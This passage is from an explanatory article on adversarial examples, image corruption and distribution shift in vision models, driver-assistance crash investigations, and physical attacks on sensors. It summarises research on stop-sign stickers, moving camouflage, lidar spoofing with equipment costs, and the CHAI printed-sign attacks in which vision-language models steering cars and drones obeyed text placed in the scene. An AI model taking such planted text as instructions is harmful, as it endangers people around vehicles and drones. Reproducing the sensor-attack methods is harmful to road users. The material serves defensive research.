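Nakkiran replied that some adversarial examples contain no useful features and instead exploit quirks of one particular network. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fool one network while ten others, trained in the same way from different random starting points, still give the correct answer. At a budget of 8/255, this fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, about as often as PGD. But only 0.8% of the resulting examples transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the stricter mislabelling experiment with these examples. The network trained on them classified 2.5% of normal test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD examples.

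The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares such quirks to bugs in the untested parts of a hastily written program. It adds that this cannot easily explain transfer, because separately written programs are unlikely to have the same bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's result and said they had never claimed that brittle features cause all adversarial examples. They argued that fixing every bug would leave the brittle features in place.

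How common each kind is depends on the budget. Crawford and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with PGD and showed the successful examples to four other networks of the same design. They counted an example as a bug if the four networks' average answer barely changed. By their loosest threshold, 64.3% of the examples were bugs at a budget of 1/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. At 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, PGD therefore almost always exploits something the networks share. Crawford and colleagues take this to be a pattern in the data, but it might also be a weakness that comes from the networks' common design.

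Bugs are also easier to remove. In the same study, small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct label in about 86% of the examples built not to transfer, but in fewer than 5% of ordinary PGD examples. A training method that favours parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly raised accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, largely by removing bugs. But at 8/255, accuracy stayed below 1%, and the attacker could still alter the brittle features with a perturbation no larger than before.

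### Limits on what can be learned

A robust classifier might exist but take too much computation to find. *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proved that for a wide range of tasks, a fairly small training set contains enough information to find a robust classifier, if one exists and computing time is unlimited. The paper also constructed a task where an accurate linear classifier is easy to learn and a robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm that uses only averages over the data can find the robust one. Most common training methods can be written in roughly this form.

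The task is artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is hard in the same way. Adversarial training produces partly robust networks in a reasonable time, which suggests that the problem is less severe for photographs than for the artificial task.

A shortage of data may be the more practical limit. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, in a simple model whose classes follow bell curves, robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. The network with 500 weights on the two-spheres task is consistent with this result, since one million examples made it extremely accurate but only the larger training set made it robust. If data are the limit, adding more should help, and training on extra images from image generators has helped produce some of the most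 robust networks.

### Categories that fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues return to geometry, but they look at the network's categories and not at the data. For a class c, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible images that it assigns to c with high confidence:

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

They collected up to a million members of each set using the same gradient search from random noise that had produced their noise-like "cat" images. To count the directions in which the members vary, they used the participation ratio, (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), where each λ is the variance along one independent direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is along a single line and 3,072 if the variation is equal in every direction of CIFAR-10's image space.

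The result was about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 10 for the real photographs in a class. A second method, which compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The gap is larger at higher resolution. For CLIP, a network that matches images to text, the sets for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters each had more than 135,000 of a possible 150,528 dimensions.

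The proposed link to adversarial examples is that a set with nearly as many dimensions as the space around it passes close to every point, including photographs of other things. To illustrate this, the researchers calculated the distance from a random image to a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D:

expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term is the distance in the directions that the ellipsoid lacks, and the second is whatever distance remains in the directions it has. With D = 3,072, the squared distance is around 500 when d is small, about the same as between two random images, and around 50 when d is 3,072. That is a large drop, but a budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of only about 3, so the calculation gets the direction of the effect right without showing that an attack would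 succeed.

The theory predicts that more robust networks have categories with fewer dimensions. This held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%. The participation ratio fell to about 250 in the most robust networks, still far above the photographs' ratio of 10. The squared distance from random noise to the category also rose, from near zero to about 600. Most images in the categories looked like noise, even for robust networks. Only the lowest-dimensional categories of the most robust networks contained some images recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

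These results are correlations. Nobody lowered the number of dimensions directly to see whether robustness increased, and adversarial training may well cause both the lower dimension and the robustness. The measurements also depend on each other. Random noise varies in all 3,072 directions, so if a network needs only a tiny change to the noise to become confident, the resulting images will vary in nearly as many directions. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, because they are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly.

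The comparison also uses a stand-in for human perception. People can recognise a cat in a drawing or under heavy noise, so the set of images they would call cats is much larger than the set of cat photographs in CIFAR-10. The safest finding seems to be that an ordinary network will confidently label almost any noise image after a very small change, which no person would do.

### Comparison with people

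Human vision also takes in a very large number of signals, yet perturbations of 8/255 don't fool people who have time to look. This is some evidence that a classifier of photographs can be robust despite having high-dimensional inputs. The comparison is a little unfair to networks, because human judgment defines the correct label of a photograph.

People make some of the same mistakes when they have less time to look. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people photographs for less than a tenth of a second, with perturbations designed to fool many networks at once. The perturbations, which were larger than usual, made people choose the wrong category more often. Turning them upside down before adding them made them much less effective, so noise alone doesn't explain the errors. Perhaps some of the brittle patterns that networks share also influence people's first impressions.

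Robust networks do not necessarily sort images as people do, which suggests that brittle features are not all that separates networks from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of the most robust networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For pairs of these networks, they used an image generator to search for pictures that the two confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures. Each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched each person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous.

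Because the researchers had searched for pictures that these particular networks classified differently, they also tested 17 other robust networks on them. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, the more robust networks did not agree with people more often. Adversarial training only controls a network's answers within a small distance of its training photographs, and these pictures lay outside that range. People may make similar errors, but no one can run a gradient search on a person's brain to find the pictures that cause them.

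### What an explicit algorithm would share

Brittle features, steep responses to wrong labels, shortages of data and hard learning problems all arise from fitting a function to examples. A rule that someone writes without using examples will not rely on a faint texture just because that texture predicted "cat" in a training set. Its author could still choose a brittle cue, but would know which cue it was. A written rule can also answer "none of these" to most inputs instead of filling the space of images with confident answers, and a trained network can do the same if its developers manage to teach it to.

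The adding-up of small changes affects any rule that sums many weak contributions and decides by a narrow margin, whether the weights come from data or from a person. A hand-written classifier with the cat-and-dog weights would fail in the same way, but a hand-written sum for the black and white images would be safe.

The theorem of Gilmer and colleagues also applies to both learned and hand-written rules. In 500 dimensions, any rule that gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong has an error within about 0.1 of a typical point. The hand-written rule for the two spheres is an exception only because it makes no errors, which is possible because a formula defines the two classes. No such formula exists for pedestrians. If photographs behave even roughly like the spheres, a hand-written pedestrian detector with a 1% error rate would have errors close to most of the images it gets right.

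## Perception failures without an attacker

Errors on inputs close to ordinary images matter more because they can occur without an attacker. Cameras have to work in fog, in glare and behind dirty lenses, and cars drive through places that their training data never covered.

Researchers call such a mismatch with the training data a distribution shift. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of a cleaning robot trained in an office that then starts work on a factory floor, where the same habits could be dangerous even if its objective is correct. They worried most about mistakes made without any warning that the input is unfamiliar.

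### Corrupted images

For several years the standard test on damaged images was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five strengths. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) reported that an ordinary network of the time averaged 45.0% accuracy on 11 of these kinds. Accuracy was highest on brightness changes (68.6%) and lowest on glass blur (26.4%), which smears the picture as frosted glass would.

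Many current systems use vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine of these models, all with downloadable weights and 4 to 30 billion parameters. The test used 869 multiple-choice questions about pictures from the MMBench benchmark, with the pictures damaged in 133 ways and the questions unchanged. On the original pictures, the models answered 85.3% to 90.7% of the questions correctly.

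Depending on the model, 64% to 90% of the mild corruptions lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. A few did much more harm, and they weren't the ones that look worst to a person. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur, which is hard to notice, lowered it by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling the image or warping it like a rubber sheet. An engineer therefore can't test a model only on the pictures that look worst and assume that it will cope with the milder ones.

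Turning the picture upside down hurt performance more than 39 of the 42 severe corruptions did. Part of that loss may come from the scoring, because the benchmark keeps the original answer even when flipping the picture changes the correct one, as it does for a question about which object is on top.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. In the Qwen3-VL family, the versions with 4 and 30 billion parameters each lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 3.8% of the settings, compared with 5.3% for the version with 8 billion. The study did not include the largest closed models, which may do better. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026), which used chemistry and mathematics questions, also found that high accuracy on clean images does not reliably predict accuracy on damaged ones.

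### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues argue that errors on noisy images and adversarial examples are two symptoms of the same fault. The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier and a photograph that it gets right. The classifier's decision boundary is a flat surface at some distance d from the photograph. Now add random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the answer, and that part also has a standard deviation of σ, however many values the image contains. So if a share μ of the noisy copies ends up on the wrong side,

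d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 away. In three dimensions, this noise typically moves a point by 0.1 × √3 ≈ 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it typically moves the point by 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54, so a typical noisy copy is about 24 times as far away as the nearest error. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the image, alters each colour value by about one step out of 255.

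The cat-and-dog classifier withstood random noise only because the noise was as small as the attacker's perturbation. By the same formula, noise with σ ≈ 0.39 would make it wrong about 1% of the time. Errors under such strong noise indicate that there are adversarial examples close to the original input.

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the linear formula still holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs fell close to the linear prediction, but the match is looser for individual images. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula therefore predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When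 any wrong class counted, PGD found an error at 0.024.

A theorem similar to the one for the two spheres holds even if the boundary is curved. If a classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, at least half of all the copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With σ = 0.1, a classifier whose typical noisy copy is at least 0.5 from any error would have to misclassify fewer than 3 noisy copies in 10 million. Networks make far more errors than that. One that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images, with σ = 0.15, classified 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise.

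The theorem applies to images near the noisy copies, though, not to those near the clean photograph. The experiments found that errors also lie close to clean photographs, but there are exceptions. For example, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for handwritten digits withstands small perturbations but handles noise no better than an ordinary network.

The argument is still useful for testing defences. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that had appeared to work only because they hid the gradient, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. Counting errors on noisy images takes far less effort than designing a new attack, and it would have shown early that these defences were flawed.

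### Gains that don't carry over

Perception failures do not all have the same cause, and training against one can make others worse. Training on noisy images raised the ImageNet network's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% and also helped somewhat with blur. But its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on low-contrast images. Adversarial training had a similar side effect on CIFAR-10. On the most severe contrast change, the network trained this way scored 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one.

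Even the gain on noise was fragile. The public copy of ImageNet-C stores its pictures as JPEG files, and compression alters the noise in ways that people can hardly see. The noise-trained network correctly classified 57% of the images with the heaviest Gaussian noise before compression, but only 10% after it. It had apparently learned to cope with one exact kind of noise. Fog and low contrast change the whole image smoothly and in a coordinated way, so there is no particular reason for training on random speckles to help with them. The geometry also doesn't apply to a photograph of an unfamiliar object, because the photograph isn't a noisy copy of anything in the training set.

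### New places, objects and cameras

Image classifiers can also make more errors on clean, sharp photographs when the photographs come from a new source. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of this drop to a statistical bias in how the new images were selected, and estimated that about 3.6 points remained unexplained. Such bias makes the effect of a small shift in the data hard to measure.

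Other researchers deliberately made the shift larger. For ObjectNet (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes from specified angles and against specified backgrounds, so a chair might be lying on its side in a bathroom. Models' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. ImageNet-A (2019) consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues kept because an ordinary network misclassified them.

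A change in camera location alone can make an image classifier perform worse. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained a network to name animals in pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. On a measure that gives every species equal weight, it scored 47.0 out of 100 on new pictures from the same cameras and 31.0 on pictures from other cameras.

Larger and more varied training sets have since removed much of the drop in accuracy on the older tests. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet and compared it with ResNet-101, a network trained only on ImageNet. The two were equally accurate on ImageNet, which makes their results on other tests easy to compare.

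| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference because the ImageNet-A photographs were selected using a network closely related to ResNet-101. The ObjectNet result doesn't have this problem.

CLIP's developers were cautious in explaining its robustness. The model read only 88% of handwritten MNIST digits correctly, worse than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels, and they found almost no similar pictures in its training data. They concluded that a huge training set mostly avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs by leaving fewer of them. If so, a perception system trained this way should do well where its data are plentiful but may still fail on rare scenes.

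### Misleading cues

Some features predict the correct label in the training data without being part of what the label means. Cows usually stand on grass, for example, so a network can lower its loss by learning to recognise grass. People can often see these cues easily, unlike the brittle features behind many adversarial examples.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, built pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50, a standard network, 22.1%. When the researchers retrained the network on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue, it chose the shape 81.4% of the time. The network had originally learned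 to favour texture because texture was a useful cue in ordinary training photographs, not because its design forced it to.

Larger models and datasets have greatly reduced this bias. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) trained a vision network with 22 billion parameters on about four billion images, and it chose the shape 87% of the time. However, fine-tuning (extra training for a narrower task) could weaken the preference for shape, according to a test of 84 CLIP models cited in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026). The paper also links reliance on texture to difficulty with blurred images, which lack the fine detail that a texture-reliant network needs.

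The wording of a question can also give vision-language models misleading cues. Saxena and colleagues also asked their questions with the pictures removed. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with ten possible answers each, the nine models scored 31% to 42% with the pictures and 20% to 27% without them, while guessing would score 10%. A model that can often infer the answer from the text may keep giving plausible answers when it fails to perceive the picture correctly. Inverting the colours lowered the models' scores by 10.1 points on MMBench but only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro, where they depended less on the pictures.

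### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

These errors would be easier to handle if the network's confidence dropped whenever its input was unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a classifier on handwritten digits, then gave it images of random noise. Its average confidence was 91%, although nobody had searched for noise that would fool it.

This kind of classifier has no output for "none of these". It computes a raw score for each digit and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, so the probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. Training shapes those gaps for images of digits but leaves them more or less arbitrary for other images.

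Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that a common type of network becomes more confident as inputs move far away from its training data. The function such a network computes is made of linear pieces, and far enough out in any given direction only one piece remains, so the gaps between class scores grow in proportion to the distance. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%. Twice as far out, the gap is about 4 and the confidence is 98%, and it approaches 100% as the distance increases. Colour values are limited, so a real image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, but the proof shows that confidence need not fall as inputs become less familiar.

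A confidence threshold still catches some failures. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs and on their own errors than on images they classify correctly. In one of Ford and colleagues' examples, a network labelled a noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence, then "submarine" with 52% confidence after JPEG compression. A system that passed control to a fallback below 60% would have caught that mistake, but not most of the noise images in the digit test.

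### Crashes on the road

In October 2024, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that perceives the road only through cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect that common conditions had impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

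NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines the suspected defect as FSD's failure to detect that glare, fog or airborne dust has degraded its view and to warn the driver. NHTSA has not established that such a defect exists or that it caused the crashes. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. In August it gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of its questions, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The investigation was still open on 13 October, when a Tesla entered a closed section of a Californian freeway and hit a parked patrol car, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The driver reportedly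 told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed that the system was active.

In March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, hit a stationary car at night in a Philadelphia work zone, and two people died. The Mach-E was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the final report from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, draws on data the Mach-E recorded in the last two seconds before impact. The camera system detected no threat. The component that combines camera and radar data registered the stationary car 0.4 seconds before the crash, but its confidence that the car was a threat was too low to trigger emergency braking.

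NTSB thinks the late detection most likely came from the radar alone, and that the system may not have treated a radar signal as enough to justify braking, since bridges and other fixed objects can cause false alarms. It did not determine why the camera system missed the car, so the crash can't be attributed to any of the four mechanisms. NTSB identified the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond, due to alcohol and distraction linked to overreliance on the automation, rather than a perception failure. It listed speeding and the carmaker's weak integration of speed control as contributing factors.

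Lowering the threshold for braking would make unnecessary braking more common. NHTSA spent four years investigating complaints that Teslas braked for no reason. The Brake Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe* describes typical cases as sudden slowing on fast roads in sunshine, with shadows across the road and nothing in the way. Most drivers overrode the system by pressing the accelerator. Reported incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the investigation, which covered 695,000 cars, in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

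## Attacks on cameras and other sensors in the physical world

None of the crashes that NHTSA and NTSB investigated involved an attacker. An attacker who wanted to cause such errors would usually have to alter an object or scene in front of the camera, the light on its way to the lens, or a sensor's measurements. Attacks on digital photographs edit the pixel values directly, but an attacker could rarely do that to a car's camera image.

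### Why printed perturbations often fail

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the obstacles to making a network misread a road sign. The distance, angle and lighting change as the car approaches. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background, which changes with the viewpoint. The camera may not record very small changes in colour, and printers don't reproduce colours exactly.

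The cat-and-dog classifier shows why a change of viewpoint matters so much. The invisible perturbation moved the score by 0.96 because each change matched the sign of its weight. Suppose the camera moves slightly, so that every change lands one pixel further along. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, most of the contributions cancel and the total is typically around 0.017, about the same as for random noise.

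In early experiments, adversarial images printed on paper still fooled a classifier when photographed almost straight on with a phone camera. In later tests, standard adversarial examples stopped working as the viewpoint changed.

### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, overcame this by including the changes of view in the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, solves

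maximise over x′: E[ log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ],

where x is the original pattern, x′ is the altered one, and t is a random transformation such as a rotation or a change of lighting. The first term rewards patterns that the classifier assigns to the target class after the transformation. The second penalises visible colour differences, and λ sets the balance between the two. E is the average over all the transformations the attacker expects, so a pattern that works from only one angle scores badly.

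For a solid object, x is the colouring of its surface. At each step, the researchers' program rendered the object in 40 random views, computed the gradient of the average, and adjusted the colours. The gradient is easy to compute because, for a fixed pose, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant. The program also simulated camera noise and printing errors.

Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a turtle with a surface designed to make a standard ImageNet classifier label it "rifle". In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it "rifle" 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and classified it correctly twice. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was less successful, with 59 "espresso" labels and 10 correct ones. The classifier labelled ordinary prints of both objects correctly every time.

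A perturbation generally has to be larger to keep working under more kinds of change. Physical attackers therefore tend to settle for patterns that people will see but ignore.

### The altered stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their search for a pattern averaged over both simulated changes and photographs of signs taken at different distances and angles, because simulation alone might miss some physical effects. They added a penalty for colours that a printer can't produce. To decide where the stickers should go, they first ran the search over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the changes in a few places. They then confined the pattern to those sensitive areas and shaped it to resemble graffiti or abstract art.

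In the laboratory, the researchers photographed the sign with the abstract-art stickers from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. The classifier labeled it "Speed Limit 45" every time, though with only 37% to 79% confidence. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a phone camera on the car, and the classifier made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled video frames.

The experiment tested a classifier that the researchers had trained themselves, not a car's complete sign-recognition system, and they used the classifier's parameters in the search. They also cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame. When they cropped less carefully, the rate of "Speed Limit 45" answers fell to 70%. In a car, a detector has to find the sign first. According to Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, follow-up work attacked YOLO, a popular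 detector, with stickers that hid a real stop sign from it in almost every frame of a video. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) also describes preliminary tests in which stickers made a detector report objects that weren't there.

### Camouflage that appears to move

A self-driving car combines detections from many frames, so an error in one frame may disappear before it reaches the planner. An attack on the whole system works better if the errors it causes are consistent across frames.

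Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, designed a fixed pattern for the body of a car that exploits the changing angle from which a passing vehicle films it. The pattern shifts the car's detected position slightly in one frame, further in the next and further again in the third. The tracker and the prediction software then infer that the car is cutting in, even if it is parked. For K frames, the search solves

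maximise over the pattern: Σ dₖ − λ Σ (dₖ₊₁ − dₖ − s)²,

where dₖ is the shift in frame k, in metres along a chosen direction, and s is the extra shift wanted from each frame to the next. The first sum rewards large shifts and the second penalises uneven ones. The researchers chose the direction and s by finding the false movement that would disturb the planner most.

They tested the pattern against three camera-based detectors by rendering it onto cars in nuScenes, a public collection of driving footage. On average, the detected position shifted by 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres in the three frames. With two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software, the simulated car braked hard in 55.3% and 62.2% of scenes that the search had not used. Patterns tailored to particular kinds of scene caused hard braking more often, in 75.6% of scenes on average. The highest rate, 87.5%, came from a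 group of only eight scenes.

Nobody has painted this pattern on a real car and driven past it, and the attack requires a lot of knowledge about its target. A pattern made for one detector shifted the position by at most 0.13 metres in either of the others. The simulated planners also seem rather sensitive. When the researchers removed the term that rewards large shifts, the position moved by only 0.12 metres in the last frame, but the planners still braked hard in 15.8% and 23.3% of scenes.

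### Printed instructions

Vision-language models can read, so an attacker can put words in front of the camera. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether signs could redirect drones and cars controlled by such models. It assumed an attacker who knows the operator's instructions to the model and can submit test images, but cannot access the model's parameters.

A plain sign often has no effect. In one example, a car was waiting for pedestrians to cross, and a sign reading "Proceed" didn't work until the researchers changed its colours. They therefore searched for effective signs in two stages. First, a language model proposed short phrases, received feedback on which ones had worked, and proposed more, up to about ten. A second program then tested random combinations of phrase and colours on a set of images, kept the most successful combinations, and tried similar ones.

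Burbano and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and InternVL2.5, a smaller model with downloadable weights.

| Task | Type of test | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (DriveLM) | Sign added digitally to real street photographs | 81.8% | 54.7% |
| Choosing a roof for a drone landing | Simulated images | 72.8% | 66.4% |
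| Finding a police car from a drone | Simulated images | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle | Printed sign, real camera | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car, sign beside the obstacle | Printed sign, real camera | 92.5% | 42.1% |

The paper's best result on the police-car task was 95.5%. On the robot car, GPT-4o gave the wrong command 4.3% of the time without a sign, and InternVL2.5 did so 17.4% of the time. With GPT-4o, signs optimised on one set of images worked about as well on new images. The researchers also tested a simulated drone in a closed loop, where the drone's actions change what it perceives next. The drone always landed on the clear roof until they put a "Safe to land" sign on a roof covered in debris, and then it landed there in 92% of flights.

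These errors differ from the turtle misclassification because the model often identified the objects correctly. In one robot-car test, GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead, noted the risk of a collision, read the sign, and concluded from it that moving forward was safe. It treated text in the scene as reliable evidence about what to do. Better perception may not help with this. The signs carried over to new images better with GPT-4o than with InternVL2.5, which the researchers attribute to GPT-4o's better reading. They did not test newer models, which may have learned to disregard such signs. Ignoring all text isn't a good solution either, because a car has to obey road workers who hold up signs.

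### Light on its way to the camera

An attacker with a projector can alter a scene without touching it, then remove the evidence by switching the projector off. The 2021 survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* describes an experiment in which researchers projected false traffic signs that a vehicle's system treated as real. Ju and colleagues cite another projector attack, AttrackZone, which diverted a tracker from its target. Projected patterns should work best at night, since daylight makes them faint.

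Many cameras record an image one row after another, which an attacker can exploit with pulsed light. A lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice can be on while the camera records some rows and off during others, leaving stripes across the picture. Timing the pulses gives the attacker some control over the stripes, so they can search for a pattern that causes errors, much as with stickers.

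### False lidar returns

Many self-driving cars also use lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their echoes. It computes

distance = speed of light × delay / 2,

so an echo after 200 billionths of a second means that an object is 30 metres away. An attacker who fires a laser of the same wavelength at the sensor can add an echo after 100 billionths of a second, and the lidar will record a point at 15 metres. With enough well-placed points, the car detects an object that doesn't exist.

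To create a convincing false object, an attacker must know where the lidar is about to scan, and newer lidars randomise their timing to prevent this. Hiding a real object is easier. The attacker fires pulses far faster than the lidar does, so that false echoes swamp the real ones and the recorded distances become almost random. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the resulting points contain almost no information that software could use to recover the original scene.

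*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a paper on lidar malware, notes that spoofing is hard to sustain against a moving vehicle because the attacker must keep the laser on target. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, showed that an attacker can sustain spoofing against a moving vehicle. Earlier attacks had worked only at vehicle speeds up to 5 km/h and distances up to 15 metres. The new system used an infrared camera to locate the lidar by the laser light it emits, and a precise motor to aim the attacker's laser at it.

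The researchers placed the system at the roadside and began the attack when the car was 110 metres away and travelling at 60 km/h. They hid objects from the lidar with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away, which they say is its braking distance. The main parts cost about $2,300. Laboratory equipment added $11,400, but the most expensive item, at $6,700, could be replaced with one costing a few hundred dollars. The tests assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height.

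Some newer lidars send pulses in pairs with a varying gap and accept only echoes with the same gap. This cut the success rate of an earlier version of the attack to 2.1%. But if the attack pulses come fast enough, some pair will have roughly the right gap by chance. Firing that fast overheats the laser, so Sato and colleagues fired only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide. The laser was off for most of each scan, so it could fire at 25 times the earlier pulse rate. In tests on three commercial lidars, the attack removed over 96% of the points within the targeted area.

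In a slower test, Sato and colleagues ran a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving program, at 5 km/h on a private road at night. It failed to detect a mock-up of a car and drove into it. Whether a hidden object would cause a crash in traffic also depends on the rest of the system. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, lists a sustained attack at close range and heavy reliance on lidar among the conditions for a crash.

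Attackers can also falsify lidar data in cheaper and less visible ways. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect the laser beams, which made objects appear or disappear without any electronics. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) altered a lidar's output with electromagnetic interference. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) used false echoes to corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position. It also presents a defence that compares this estimate with data from onboard motion sensors, which a laser can't affect.

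The lidar's distance formula is an explicit algorithm, and it works as intended during a laser attack. The error is in the timing data, so the attack would also mislead a hand-written detector. Other attacks depend on the learned detector. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an experiment in which the lidar measured everything correctly, but a specially shaped object on a car's roof made the detector miss the whole car 80% of the time.

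### Tests on commercial cars

Most of these experiments used research models or open-source software. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled the sign-recognition system of a commercial car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how far such results generalise. They used stickers to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four recent car models from best-selling US brands. Because the cars' software is secret, they designed the stickers using two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

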